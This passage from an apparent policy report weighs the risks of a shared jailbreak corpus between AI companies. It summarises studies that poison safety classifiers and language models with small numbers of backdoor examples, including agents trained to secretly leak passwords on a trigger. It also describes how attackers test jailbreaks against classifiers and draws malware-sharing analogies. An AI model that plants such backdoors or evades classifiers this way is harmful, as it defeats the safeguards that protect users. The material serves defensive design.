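The value of speed depends on how many attacks succeed while the company waits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new type of jailbreak succeeds 100 times a day at a company. The company can get one example from the corpus on day 4, which cuts daily successes to a fifteenth, or 25 examples on day 14, which cuts them to a thirtieth.

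| Delivery | Successes before retraining | Successes after retraining, to day 60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example on day 4 | 400 | 373 | 773 |
| 25 examples on day 14 | 1,400 | 153 | 1,553 |

The larger delivery would do better than the smaller one only after 294 days. The corpus's organisers could also send the first example immediately and the others as they arrive, so they have little reason to wait for a complete set.

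Fast sharing is less useful when a single successful attack could be catastrophic. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response alone may not be enough in these cases, because the company has to observe an attack before it can learn from it. If one of the 400 early successes gave someone the missing step in building a weapon, retraining on day 4 would be too late. For such harms, the most valuable attacks are those that paid testers find before a model's release.

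## How little false data it takes to corrupt a classifier

A safety classifier can learn to block a new type of jailbreak from very few examples, and it can learn a false rule just as easily. In three studies from 2026, researchers corrupted safety classifiers with 25 to 128 poisoned training examples. A shared corpus with hundreds of thousands of prompts could contain that many without anyone noticing.

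### Correctly labelled files that mislead

Many security vendors train malware classifiers on files from crowdsourced feeds such as VirusTotal, with the engines' verdicts as labels. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, tested what an attacker could achieve without any control over those labels. The attack has four steps:

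1. The attacker chooses a combination of file properties that has nothing to do with whether a program is harmful.
2. The attacker adds the combination to harmless programs and submits them. The engines correctly label them clean.
3. A vendor trains on these files, and its classifier learns to treat the combination as a sign of a harmless program.
4. The attacker gives new malware the same combination, and the classifier lets it through.

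The combination is the trigger of a backdoor. Every label in the training set is right, so checking the labels again would reveal nothing.

The main test used EMBER, a public collection with 600,000 Windows programs for training, half of them malicious. The researchers poisoned 1% of the training set, or 6,000 files, then added the trigger to malware that the classifier had recognised before the attack. With the most effective trigger, the classifier recognised less than 3% of this malware. Even with only 1,500 poisoned files, it recognised less than half. Accuracy on ordinary files barely changed, so a routine test would not have revealed the problem.

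These figures are for an attacker who can change any property of a file, but many changes would break a real program. When the researchers used only the 17 properties that their editing tool could change, the classifier still caught 56% of the malware with the trigger. More than a third of the malware they altered also stopped working. A prompt doesn't have to run as a program, so someone poisoning a jailbreak corpus would face fewer constraints.

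Severi and colleagues also tried three filters that look for suspicious groups of files. One found all 6,000 poisoned files when the trigger was an unusual combination, but only about 200 when the trigger imitated combinations common in real harmless programs. This stealthier attack was also weaker, getting about 17% of the malware with the trigger past the classifier instead of 44%.

A jailbreak corpus should accept harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, but this would open it to the same attack. Someone could submit harmless prompts that share an odd feature, and honest judges would correctly label them harmless.

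### Counting examples instead of percentages

Researchers used to describe poisoning mainly in percentages. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr studied companies that pay people to write prompts and choose the better of two answers. Such a company trains a reward model to imitate these choices, then trains its chat model to earn high scores from the reward model. Rando and Tramèr simulated a worker who adds a secret word to harmful prompts and always prefers the more harmful answer.

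Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212) cut the reward model's accuracy on prompts with the secret word from 75% to 44%, so it preferred the harmful answer more often than not. Its accuracy on other prompts stayed the same. Corrupting the final chat model required poisoning about 5%, or roughly 2,100 comparisons. The 0.5% figure is more relevant to safety classifiers because a classifier, like a reward model, scores text, and no second model has to learn from its scores.

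In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the percentage of poisoned training data can be a misleading guide to how much an attack needs. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added documents to the training data that were meant to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 documents were enough to do this, but 100 were not. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text.

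The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished chat model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, probably because clean examples hardly ever contain the trigger, so adding more doesn't teach the model to ignore it.

Some backdoors can take more than 250 poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents to secretly upload a user's passwords once the date reached a certain year. In 161 training runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and most attempts needed about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data.

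Later training can also weaken a backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned a model's original training text, then used clean data to train the model as an agent. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 tries at each. Someone who plants a few hundred documents on the web may therefore achieve little against a finished product. A safety classifier has less of this protection because fine-tuning on labelled examples is usually its last training step.

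### Experiments on safety classifiers

Few researchers have poisoned safety classifiers directly. The most relevant experiment for AI companies is reported in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. The researchers trained a classifier to detect requests related to biological harm, and added to its training data harmful requests that contained a trigger and were labelled "harmless". It took 32 of these requests to create a reliable backdoor, whether the training set had about 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples.

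In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) needed 25 mislabelled examples to corrupt a small classifier that detects prompt injections. About 15 were enough for a model nearly five times as large, so a more capable classifier may be easier to corrupt.

In both studies, the attacker controls the labels. Bowers and colleagues considered a company insider, and Lelle considered someone who publishes a ready-made classifier for others to download. An ordinary contributor to a shared corpus would have the same control if the organisers accepted contributors' labels, much as JailbreakDB takes most of its labels from its sources.

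In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed that an outsider can do similar damage by submitting only jailbreaks that work. They attacked the rapid-response method of Peng and colleagues, which trains a classifier on generated variants of each new jailbreak. Each poisoned submission also contained instructions that made the variant-writing model produce texts of the attacker's choosing, which the system automatically labelled harmful. Anyone who tested the submission itself would have found an ordinary jailbreak.

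| Classifier | Poisoned training examples | Share of training set | Harmful texts with the trigger that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (Lelle) | 25 | 4.2% | 100% |
| Biological harm (Bowers and colleagues) | 32 | 0.1–0.4% | About 100% |
| Anthropic's internal classifier (Bowers and colleagues) | 32 | Not given | 67% |
| Anthropic's internal classifier (Bowers and colleagues) | 128 | Not given | 100% |
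| Llama Guard 4 (Huang and colleagues) | About 60, from 18 submissions | 1% | Up to 96% |

The results for Anthropic's internal classifier come from a single training run at each level of poisoning. Huang and colleagues used Google's Gemini models to write the variants because GPT and Claude models refused to. They note that Anthropic's safeguards use rapid response, but the experiment doesn't show that Anthropic's own system has this weakness.

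### What an attacker might want

The backdoors above serve an attacker who wants to get a particular harmful request past the classifier later. The attacker needs the classifier to work normally the rest of the time, since a company wouldn't deploy one that had obviously become worse. Some of the classifiers that Bowers and colleagues poisoned got worse at blocking other attacks, which testers might have noticed, though Anthropic's internal classifier lost little of this ability.

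An attacker might instead want the classifier to block harmless requests, as the doctored files of 2013 made Microsoft's antivirus products block printer software. Huang and colleagues produced this effect with the same 18 submissions. One poisoned classifier flagged 98% of questions about professional law, and another flagged 95% of questions that mentioned ChatGPT. A competitor could use such an attack to make a rival's product useless to lawyers. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) had already described how attackers could use a safeguard's false positives to shut out legitimate users, partly through poisoned fine-tuning.

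An attacker can also do harm by wasting reviewers' time, without corrupting any classifier. Suppose the organisers can check 500 submissions a day, and somebody has a language model write 5,000 plausible ones. If reviewers take submissions in order, a real new jailbreak that arrives the next morning waits about ten days. If it is used successfully 100 times a day, as in the earlier example, the delay allows about 1,000 extra successes. Nobody seems to have tried this on a jailbreak corpus, but it requires much less skill than planting a backdoor.

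### One contributor with 250 prompts

Suppose a shared corpus holds 400,000 prompts, and its organisers allow nobody to contribute more than 1% of them. One contributor supplies 250 harmful requests, each with a secret trigger and a false label of "harmless". These make up 0.0625% of the corpus, a sixteenth of the contributor's limit.

| Prompts in the corpus | Share made up by 250 prompts | Prompts one contributor may add under a 1% limit |
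|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 0.625% | 400 |
| 400,000 | 0.0625% | 4,000 |
| 4,000,000 | 0.00625% | 40,000 |

If the limit on each contributor is a percentage of the corpus, each can add more poisoned examples as the corpus grows, but the number needed for a backdoor stays about the same. The 400,000-prompt corpus would need a limit under 0.008% to keep each contributor below the 32 examples that worked for Bowers and colleagues.

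Random checks also give reviewers false confidence. If they reread 4,000 of the prompts, they can expect to see two or three of the 250 false ones. But if honest contributors mislabel 2% of their prompts, the sample also contains about 80 innocent mistakes, so two or three more are unlikely to stand out. If the contributor had submitted only 32 false prompts, there would be a 72% chance that the sample contained none of them.

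How a company samples its training data also matters. A random sample of 12,500 prompts would contain about eight of the 250 poisoned prompts, probably too few for a backdoor. But a few sources dominate collections such as JailbreakDB, so the company might instead take 250 prompts from each of 50 sources. If the contributor counts as one of those sources, this sample includes all 250.

Nobody has published this experiment on a jailbreak corpus of 400,000 prompts. Bowers and colleagues stopped at about 33,000 examples, and Souly and colleagues fine-tuned with at most about 100,000 clean examples. A reasonable guess is that a few hundred prompts would still be enough, but the exact number probably depends on the classifier and the trigger.

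### Checking who contributes and how much

Identity checks make it harder to open dozens of accounts, and they give the organisers someone to hold responsible. But they can't show that a contributor has good intentions, and an insider at a member company would pass any of them. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that one ordinary user could plant false claims in a model for everyone by writing prompts and voting on the answers, without breaking any rules.

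Honest contributors can also pass on poisoned data without knowing it. Lelle cites a study in which several participants jointly trained a language model and the poisoned data was spread among honest participants. Less than 10% of the data was poisoned, yet the attack succeeded more than 85% of the time, and defences designed to catch malicious participants failed to detect it. Strict identity checks would also put off casual contributors. Most of the accounts that Shen and colleagues found sharing jailbreaks did so only once, and few such people would prove their identity to submit a single prompt.

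A cap on contributions works better as a fixed number than as a percentage. With a cap of 20 prompts per contributor, someone would need 13 accounts to submit 250 prompts but only two to submit 32, so the cap's effectiveness depends on how well identity checks stop people from opening multiple accounts.

Such a low cap would also exclude a lot of honest work. A cap of 20 per person would have kept at most 6,480 of the 38,961 attacks that Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers wrote. The loss might be tolerable, because the busiest workers often repeated themselves. The organisers also have to count generated variants, since the 18 submissions in Huang and colleagues' experiment became about 60 training examples.

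### Holding submissions back and labelling them again

In a quarantine, the organisers hold new submissions for a few weeks before anyone trains on them. The delay gives the organisers time to spot a burst of similar prompts or receive a complaint about the contributor. It would probably have helped Microsoft in 2013, when the crafted files arrived only a day before the false alarms. But a backdoor does nothing visible until somebody uses the trigger, so a patient attacker can wait until the quarantine is over.

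Quarantine also delays the response to real attacks. During the delay, a company could block close copies of a new jailbreak with a temporary text filter like the one Peng and colleagues tested.

Independent relabelling means that the organisers ignore the contributor's label and have someone else judge the text. Rando and Tramèr suggest a simple version for human feedback, where one person writes the prompt and another rates the answers. This counters attacks that depend on false labels, but the relabelling has to be very accurate. If it corrects 90% of the false labels, 25 of the contributor's 250 remain, which is as many as Lelle needed, and an attacker who expects the check can submit more.

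Relabelling does not stop the attack that Severi and colleagues tested, because the labels were already correct. The submissions in Huang and colleagues' attack were also real jailbreaks, and the false labels appeared only when the system generated variants, so the organisers would need to label the variants as well. At one minute per text, checking 250 submissions would take about four hours, but checking 1,000 variants of each would take more than 4,000 hours, so a model would have to check most of them.

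Models make mistakes at this task too. Huang and colleagues had a language model screen submissions for hidden instructions, and it missed 10% of the poisoned submissions and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean ones. An attacker who needed 18 poisoned submissions to get through would have to submit about 175, and a contributor with so many rejections should attract attention.

A stronger remedy was to have the variants written by a model trained to ignore instructions in the text it processes. The classifier then wrongly flagged none of the law questions, down from 98%. However, Huang and colleagues used fixed instructions, and they warn that an attacker who adapted the instructions might do better.

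*Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes having a model rewrite training texts to remove poison. Rewriting could destroy a trigger that depends on exact wording, but the rewriting model would have to ignore any instructions hidden in those texts. Some poison may survive any cleaning. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack on language models that defeats "unrealistically strong dataset-level defences".

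### Clean tests and withdrawal

A company can test each retrained classifier on a trusted set of prompts that no contributor could have influenced. This can reveal mass refusals if the test covers whatever the attacker targeted. Huang and colleagues poisoned one classifier to block questions written in HTML, the code used for web pages. It flagged all of them, but no more than 0.3% of the same questions in four other formats. The classifier would have scored extremely well on a test without any HTML. The company should therefore report false positives separately for each subject and format.

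Tests on ordinary prompts rarely reveal a backdoor, because the tester doesn't know the trigger. Lelle's poisoned classifier was still about 95% accurate on these prompts. Lelle developed a test that adds many different phrases to prompts and checks for suspicious changes in the classifier's verdicts. It separated every poisoned classifier from the clean ones when some of the phrases resembled the trigger. When none did, it found 83% to 87% of the poisoned classifiers with no false alarms. One of the test's two measures failed completely on a trigger made of common English words.

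If the organisers find a malicious contributor, they need to be able to withdraw everything that person supplied. To do that, they have to record the origin of every prompt, and each company has to record which variants it generated from which submission. The company can then train a new classifier without the withdrawn prompts and their variants, which is practical when a classifier needs only tens of thousands of examples.

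Retraining works only if the organisers have found nearly all the poison. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that any poison left in the data puts the backdoor into the new model. Suppose our contributor had spread the 250 prompts evenly over five accounts, and the organisers found four of the accounts. The remaining 50 prompts would still be more than the 32 that Bowers and colleagues needed.

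Companies could instead try to remove the poisoned examples' influence from a trained model, which researchers call unlearning. *MUBox* (2025) tested several unlearning methods on image classifiers and found that success depended heavily on the type of poisoning. *Hard to Forget* (2021) showed that an attacker can slow the process by contributing data crafted to take unusually long to unlearn, then asking for its deletion. For a small safety classifier, retraining from an unpoisoned starting model is probably safer. If the company keeps a dated copy of each earlier version, it could use one of those in the meantime.

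## Who may search the collection, and what is safe to release

Attackers can benefit from a shared collection without corrupting it. Malware authors have used VirusTotal to check whether antivirus engines would catch their programs, and companies have exposed confidential documents by uploading them there. The organisers of a jailbreak corpus would face both problems, and would also have to decide whether to keep harmful outputs.

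### Malware authors who tested first

A malware author can upload a new program to VirusTotal, change the code if any antivirus engines flag it, and try again until none does. The security researcher Brandon Dixon spotted several hacking groups doing this, two of them linked to governments, according to Engadget's *Hackers are using Google's antivirus tool to test their attacks* (2014). Some groups also ran old malware through the site to make it usable again.

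Other attackers tested their programs on Anubis, a public sandbox that runs submitted programs in isolation and reports what they do. In *Needles in a Haystack*, Graziano, Canali and colleagues (2015) narrowed 32 million files from Anubis to 121,000 that came from ordinary users and that neither Symantec nor VirusTotal had seen before. They then grouped similar files submitted within a week of one another, and trained a classifier to recognise groups that looked like successive versions of one program.

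The classifier found 3,038 such groups, of which 1,474 were malicious. In one case, somebody submitted three versions of a program within 15 minutes, each less than a minute after building it. Detecting the malicious programs took 135 days on average, and they infected thousands of computers in 13 countries. The classifier was trained on only 157 examples, so the number of groups is approximate.

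Anubis had also received files from famous attacks long before anyone described those attacks publicly. The gap was one month for Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and 44 months for the spying program Regin. Graziano later explained on a Cisco blog that vendors usually detect a threat within hours, and that they had mislabelled these files without connecting them to a larger campaign. The gaps are therefore not a reliable measure of how long detection took. Some of the early copies may have come from victims.

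*Survey of Machine Learning Techniques for Malware Analysis* (2017) points out that a service that keeps its submissions can learn from attackers who use it to test their malware. The organisers of a jailbreak corpus could likewise look for accounts that submit small variations of a prompt and stop once they reach one that no safety classifier flags. Companies most need to see that last version.

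### Scanners that kept criminals' files secret

Anyone who tests malware on VirusTotal also gives the antivirus vendors a copy. Some criminals therefore paid for scanners that promised not to share files, and Scan4You was one of the largest. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* states that Ruslans Bondars ran it from at least 2009 until 2016 and that it had thousands of users. One customer tested malware that later stole about 40 million payment card numbers from U.S. shops. Another developed Citadel, a malware toolkit that infected more than 11 million computers, and built Scan4You into it so that users could check their malware without visiting the website.

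Scan4You went offline in May 2017, after the FBI had Bondars and a second suspect arrested in Latvia and extradited, according to Trend Micro's *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted*. A jury convicted Bondars in May 2018 of conspiracy and of aiding computer intrusion. Legitimate scanners also show users which engines flag a file, so prosecutors had to distinguish his service from them. One difference they gave was that legitimate scanners share files with the antivirus industry and disclose this to their users.

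Other services replaced Scan4You. In May 2025, American, Dutch and Finnish police seized the website of AVCheck, which CyberScoop (2025) describes as a large service of the same kind. Undercover officers had first bought services from the seized sites to confirm that the services were meant for crime, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*.

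Even these scanners leak information, because malware sellers post links to clean scan results in their advertisements. Recorded Future's *Uncover Unseen Malware Samples With No Distribute Scanners* describes how the security firm collected these links from criminal forums. Two criminal scanners had checked one advertised program, a hidden cryptocurrency miner, more than a month before it reached an ordinary multi-scanner repository.

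### What a verdict gives away

Contributors to VirusTotal want to know which engines caught a file, and the same information helps an attacker avoid them. Suppose 5% of an attacker's rewordings of a jailbreak would get past every classifier in a shared corpus. Without feedback, a single attempt has a 5% chance of success. If the attacker can first test 60 rewordings on the corpus, the chance of finding at least one that works is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%.

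The testing also has a drawback for the attacker if the organisers keep the prompts. The organisers then have all 60 rewordings, including the successful one, and the companies can train on them within days. An attacker who needs the jailbreak only once may accept this, but one who hopes to use or sell it for months has good reason to test elsewhere.

Attackers can already test jailbreaks in many other places. Anyone with an account can try a prompt on the AI product itself, although the company may notice and close the account. Anyone can also download an open safety classifier such as Llama Guard and test prompts on it privately, without limit. This gives an attacker the kind of private testing that Scan4You sold, and there is no operator to arrest. Verdicts from the collection would therefore help an attacker little against public classifiers. They would help more against a company's private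 classifier, particularly if one submission tested the classifiers of ten companies at once.

Vendors on VirusTotal protect themselves partly by hiding some detections, as Abrams described. Abrams also mentions cloud detections that a vendor can set to flag a file only when VirusTotal or a test laboratory scans it. Both practices make the report less reliable for attackers, who can't be sure that a clean result means the product will miss the file, and equally unreliable for researchers who use the verdicts as labels.

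The corpus's operators could avoid this conflict by showing member companies every verdict but telling outside contributors only that their prompts have been accepted. Contributors would get the details after the companies have had time to respond. But honest contributors wouldn't know for weeks whether they had found anything new, and quick feedback is part of what makes contests attractive.

### Confidential files and private prompts

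Many people who upload files to VirusTotal don't realise that they are publishing them. In 2019 the security firm Otorio found industrial companies' project files there, and warned that such files could reveal anything from supply chains to a building's entry points. Carrier Management (2019) reports that Otorio wanted companies to know about the problem so that they would fix it.

Automation makes such mistakes more common. In March 2022, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security warned that organisations were automatically or semi-automatically sending suspicious email attachments to VirusTotal, including some confidential documents, according to ThreatDown's *Why you shouldn’t automate your VirusTotal uploads*.

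Services that scan web links have the same fault. Some links contain a secret code that works as a key, for example to reset a password or open a booking. *When Security Becomes a Risk Factor* (Theobald, 2026) describes LeakyLinks, a study in which Ali Mustafa and colleagues collected more than two million links that six scanning services had published. Over 4,000 of them gave access to sensitive information, including visa documents. When the researchers submitted links to decoy pages, outsiders visited the pages, although nothing proved that the visitors meant harm. If the services hid potentially sensitive links by default, more than 99% of links would still be public.

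An AI company that automatically sent every blocked prompt to a shared corpus would repeat the mistake on a larger scale. At the hypothetical company in the first section, about 99% of the forwarded prompts would come from innocent users, some asking about an illness or pasting in a contract. These harmless lookalikes are the most useful examples for reducing a classifier's false positives, but they are also among the most private.

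LeakyLinks screened links for sensitive material with a language model on the researchers' own servers, so they had to read only a small part of that material and sent none of it to outside services. An AI company could screen its prompts in the same way and have a model write new ones with the same features but without the personal details. People would still have to check samples, because a prompt that mentions a rare disease and a small town may identify somebody even after the name is removed.

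### Four ways to release malware

Researchers who share malware have tried to give defenders enough data to train on without handing out working malware. They have released live files, disarmed files, lists of the files' measured properties, and hashes.

MalwareBazaar is a non-profit service that collects malware from security workers and shares the live files with others. In *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making*, Haq, Abhishta and colleagues used records of 635,478 files that people had submitted to it between September 2020 and November 2023. A defender can do anything with a live file, including run it to see what it does, but so can an attacker.

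*SOREL-20M*, from the security firms Sophos and ReversingLabs, includes 9,919,251 disarmed malware files. The firms set two fields at the start of each file to zero, which prevents the program from running (Harang and Rudd, 2020). The rest of the file is intact, so researchers can search it for new signs of malware. Sophos (2020) acknowledged that a skilled attacker could learn techniques from the files or repair them, but judged that attackers had easier and cheaper sources of malware.

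EMBER, the collection that Severi and colleagues poisoned in their experiments, contains measured properties of files, called features. Its latest version covers more than 3.2 million files and describes each with up to 2,568 numbers, such as the file's size and how often certain strings occur in it. These numbers can't be run as malware. But Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, also published code for downloading the original files from VirusTotal with an account that allows it, which in effect lets VirusTotal decide who gets the malware.

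| Form | What a defender can do with it | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Live file (MalwareBazaar) | Run it, measure anything, train any classifier | A working program |
| Disarmed file (SOREL-20M) | Find new features and train on them, but not run it | The code, and a working program after repairs |
| Features (EMBER) | Train on features that somebody else chose | Some idea of what scanners look for |
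| Hash | Recognise exact copies, or request the file elsewhere | Knowledge that defenders have the file |

Releasing data in a safer form, such as features without the original files, limits research in ways that are hard to predict. Harang and Rudd criticised the first EMBER collection because nobody could use it to invent better features or to study realistic disguised malware. Features can also become outdated. The software that calculated EMBER's earlier features depended on old versions of another program and became difficult to install. Anyone who has only the old feature values can't calculate new ones without getting the files again.

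Disarming can also mislead a classifier. If every malicious file in a training set has the same two fields set to zero and no clean file does, the classifier can separate them using those fields alone. Neither SOREL-20M nor EMBER includes the clean files themselves, because they are often copyrighted software. A researcher with a new feature can therefore measure how much malware it catches in SOREL-20M, but has to find clean files elsewhere to count false positives.

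### Why these forms don't suit prompts

A hash identifies only an exact copy. If 20 words in a jailbreak each have one good synonym, an attacker can write it in 2^20, or 1,048,576, ways that have the same meaning but different hashes. A company that received the hash of one version couldn't use it to recognise the others or to train a classifier.

Malware has this problem to a lesser degree. When Recorded Future collected hashes from criminal scanners in early 2018, 75% of them had never appeared on an ordinary multi-scanner repository. Recorded Future pointed out that some of the files came from kits that produce a new hash whenever a criminal changes the server that controls the malware, so part of the 75% may have been familiar programs rather than secret malware.

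Joyce and colleagues kept near-copies out of EMBER2024 with TLSH, a hash that gives similar files similar values. At the cut-off they chose, it wrongly matches unrelated files about twice in 100,000 comparisons. TLSH would probably find lightly edited copies in a jailbreak corpus, but it compares characters, so it would miss a translation or a thorough rewording.

The closest equivalent to EMBER's features is an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model calculates to represent a text's meaning. Rewordings of a prompt usually have similar embeddings, and a company can train a small classifier on the embeddings. However, all the members would have to use the same embedding model, and replacing it would make the old embeddings useless. Embeddings are also a poor way to keep prompts secret, because a program can often reconstruct a short text from its embedding.

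Disarming works worst of all for jailbreaks. Changing certain fields in a malware file stops it from running, but a jailbreak is just text, and anyone who can read it can use it. Removing the harmful request still leaves the reusable template that an attacker wants, while removing the template leaves a plain harmful request, with no example of the technique for a classifier to learn from. Members who want to train on one another's jailbreaks therefore have to receive readable prompts, so the organisers can control the risk only by choosing who gets them and when.

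### Prompts go stale, but weapon instructions don't

Most jailbreaks become less dangerous over time, as Shen and colleagues' forum collection showed. Suppose a corpus holds 10,000 working jailbreaks and 1,000 outputs with correct instructions for making something dangerous. If half of the remaining jailbreaks stop working every six months, a thief who copies the corpus two years later gets 625 working jailbreaks, but all 1,000 sets of instructions are still correct.

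An old jailbreak will keep working on a model whose weights people have already downloaded, because the company can't fix those copies. This adds little risk, though, since someone with the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing. Combining old techniques is a more serious concern, because Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that it still produced universal jailbreaks.

Outputs vary much more in how dangerous they are. A vague or incorrect answer about explosives helps nobody, and storing an insulting poem does no further damage. A detailed, correct procedure for making a toxin stays dangerous because no software update can make it harmless. Labels can increase the danger. A model's answers may include many plausible procedures that don't work, and an attacker couldn't easily tell them from the correct ones. But if experts have marked the correct ones so that companies can train on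 them, anyone who steals the collection gets those labels too.

Only companies that train output classifiers need the outputs, and large companies can generate their own, as Anthropic does. Corpus organisers could therefore choose not to store weapon instructions. Each company would keep its own dangerous outputs and contribute the prompt, the verdict and a general description of the output, such as "a detailed answer about a restricted chemical". Other members couldn't check that verdict, but they could run the prompt on their own models and judge the answers.

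The organisers could also store outputs with the critical details removed. This has the same drawback as disarmed malware, because a classifier might learn that black bars or missing numbers are signs of harm. Making the same cuts in harmless texts would prevent that. A classifier trained on such texts may still be worse at telling a usable procedure from a general explanation, since the two differ in those details.

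### How gates work and fail

Existing AI collections cover most of the range between open and closed. Among the contests described earlier, LLMail-Inject published every submission, Gandalf added a licence against misuse, and the contest on hidden instructions published only 95 attacks. WildChat has an open version without the conversations that automatic filters rated toxic, and a full version for people who explain their research purpose.

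A licence deters people who care about breaking it, such as companies and universities, but not criminals. For stricter control, the people who run a collection can check who is asking for access. In 2019, VirusTotal told reporters that it screened all customers before giving them access to data and cut off those who abused it, according to CDRinfo. However, cutting off customers doesn't recover the files they have already downloaded.

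On 29 June 2023, a VirusTotal employee accidentally uploaded a list of the company's paying customers, with the email addresses of their administrators. VirusTotal's *Apology and Update on Recent Accidental Data Exposure* (2023) explains that only partners and paying customers could see the file, and that the company removed it within an hour. Many customers have VirusTotal search new uploads for their own web domains, and those searches flagged the file. The Austrian newspaper Der Standard still reported on the list on 17 July. Cyber Daily's *Google’s VirusTotal apologises for accidental data leak* (2023) reports that the list covered about 5,600 customers, and that Der Standard and the German magazine Der Spiegel confirmed it was authentic. The Hacker News' *VirusTotal Data Leak* (2023) reports that the customers included the FBI and the National Security Agency.

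No hacker had broken in, and no anonymous user could have downloaded the file, so a copy presumably got out through somebody with legitimate access. The more people have access, the more likely such a leak becomes. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance every year of leaking the collection or having it stolen, independently of the others.

| Members with access | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
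|---|---|
| 20 | 2% |
| 500 | 39% |
| 5,600 | 99.6% |

Restricting access to hundreds of members can keep a new jailbreak from the public for a few weeks while companies respond, but it is unlikely to keep anything secret for ten years. It therefore suits prompts, which lose their value over time, much better than weapon instructions. Letting members search the prompts but not download the whole collection would also limit the loss from one stolen account.

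Copies can also bypass access controls. Users fill in a form and accept terms before downloading WildJailbreak, but JailbreakDB includes many of the same prompts, so people can now read those without completing the form. The organisers of a shared corpus would have to decide in advance whether members may republish what they receive.

Access to test questions also needs to be restricted, because if developers train on them, a good score no longer shows that a model can handle unfamiliar attacks. Gray Swan therefore keeps its benchmark items private and publishes only the results. In November 2026, it listed a 1.4% chance that one attempt would break GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards on chemical weapons, compared with 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Outsiders can compare these figures but can't check whether the answers counted as breaks would have helped anyone make a weapon.

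### Material that nobody may keep

Restricting access to the collection doesn't help with images of child sexual abuse, because in most countries possessing them is a crime, whatever the purpose. Someone who gets an image generator to produce such an image might attach it to a report as proof, and the organisers would then possess illegal material before any of them had looked at it.

Publishing links instead of images doesn't avoid the problem. LAION-5B was a public list of more than five billion links to images, which developers used to train image generators. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that it contained links to more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse, and the organisation behind it took the list offline. It released a cleaned version in 2024, after checking the list against links and hashes from child-protection organisations.

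Hashes work far better for abusive images than for prompts, since people often pass on the same image with little or no change, and some hashes tolerate resizing. They can't identify an image that a model has just generated. The safest rule for a jailbreak corpus is probably to accept only text, tell contributors not to attach images, and direct them to organisations legally allowed to receive such reports. A company could still submit the prompt and a note that the image generator had failed. Sexual text about children may also be illegal in some countries, so even a text-only corpus would need legal advice in each country where it operates.

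### The case for openness

Before EMBER, most researchers tested malware classifiers on private files, so nobody could tell whether one method was better than another or had just been tested on easier files. EMBER's release let researchers compare methods on the same files. Joyce and colleagues count more than 600 papers that cite the first EMBER collection, from over 350 institutions, and some schools use it in teaching. They found that 36% of the papers were about defence and 18% about attack. The attack papers may also help defenders, because they show vendors what to fix.

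Small developers benefit most from open data. A large AI company sees attacks on its own products every day and can pay people to find more, but a start-up or a university has neither the traffic nor the money. Admitting only companies that could contribute a lot to the corpus would exclude the developers with the weakest safeguards and leave attackers with easy targets. Ganguli and colleagues published the attacks Anthropic had collected for a similar reason.

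Outsiders also find mistakes that a collection's owners missed. Piet and colleagues could find the harmless prompts among Shen and colleagues' jailbreaks because the collection was public. Members of a closed collection could make the same check, but they may have less reason to publish an embarrassing result, and several might overlook the same mistakes.

Sophos defended its release of SOREL-20M by arguing that attackers could already get malware more easily elsewhere. That argument is strong for old jailbreaks that anyone can find on a forum, but it doesn't apply to a new jailbreak that one researcher has reported privately, or to a correct weapon procedure that no public source contains. The organisers would have to decide whether releasing each item would give attackers anything they don't already have.

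Delaying release can make a sample safer to publish. EMBER2024 includes a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that no engine on VirusTotal detected at first. Joyce and colleagues included a file only if five or more unrelated engines detected it in a new scan at least 30 days later. The set is valuable because it is difficult. A classifier that scored 0.997 on the ordinary test, where 1 is perfect, scored 0.57 when these files replaced the usual malware, although part of the drop came from malware being much rarer in that test. The operators of a jailbreak corpus could likewise publish a prompt once most members' classifiers catch it. Researchers would still get hard examples within months, but the prompts would mostly no longer work for attackers, except against developers who hadn't retrained.

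## The private exchange between AI companies and the proposed clearinghouse

The largest AI companies already share jailbreaks privately under an agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of AI developers, signed in March 2025. Outsiders know little about what the companies exchange, and independent researchers have no part in it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would take reports from anyone.

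### What the Forum's members share

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names the six companies in the exchange: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers three kinds of information:

- flaws in AI models, including jailbreaks and data poisoning
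- threats, such as who is attacking the models and how
- dangerous capabilities, for example in biological weapons or cyberattacks

Members may use what they receive only for listed safety purposes, which include improving defences against known attacks and generating synthetic data to fix known safety gaps. A company could therefore use another member's jailbreak in the rapid-response method that Peng and colleagues tested.

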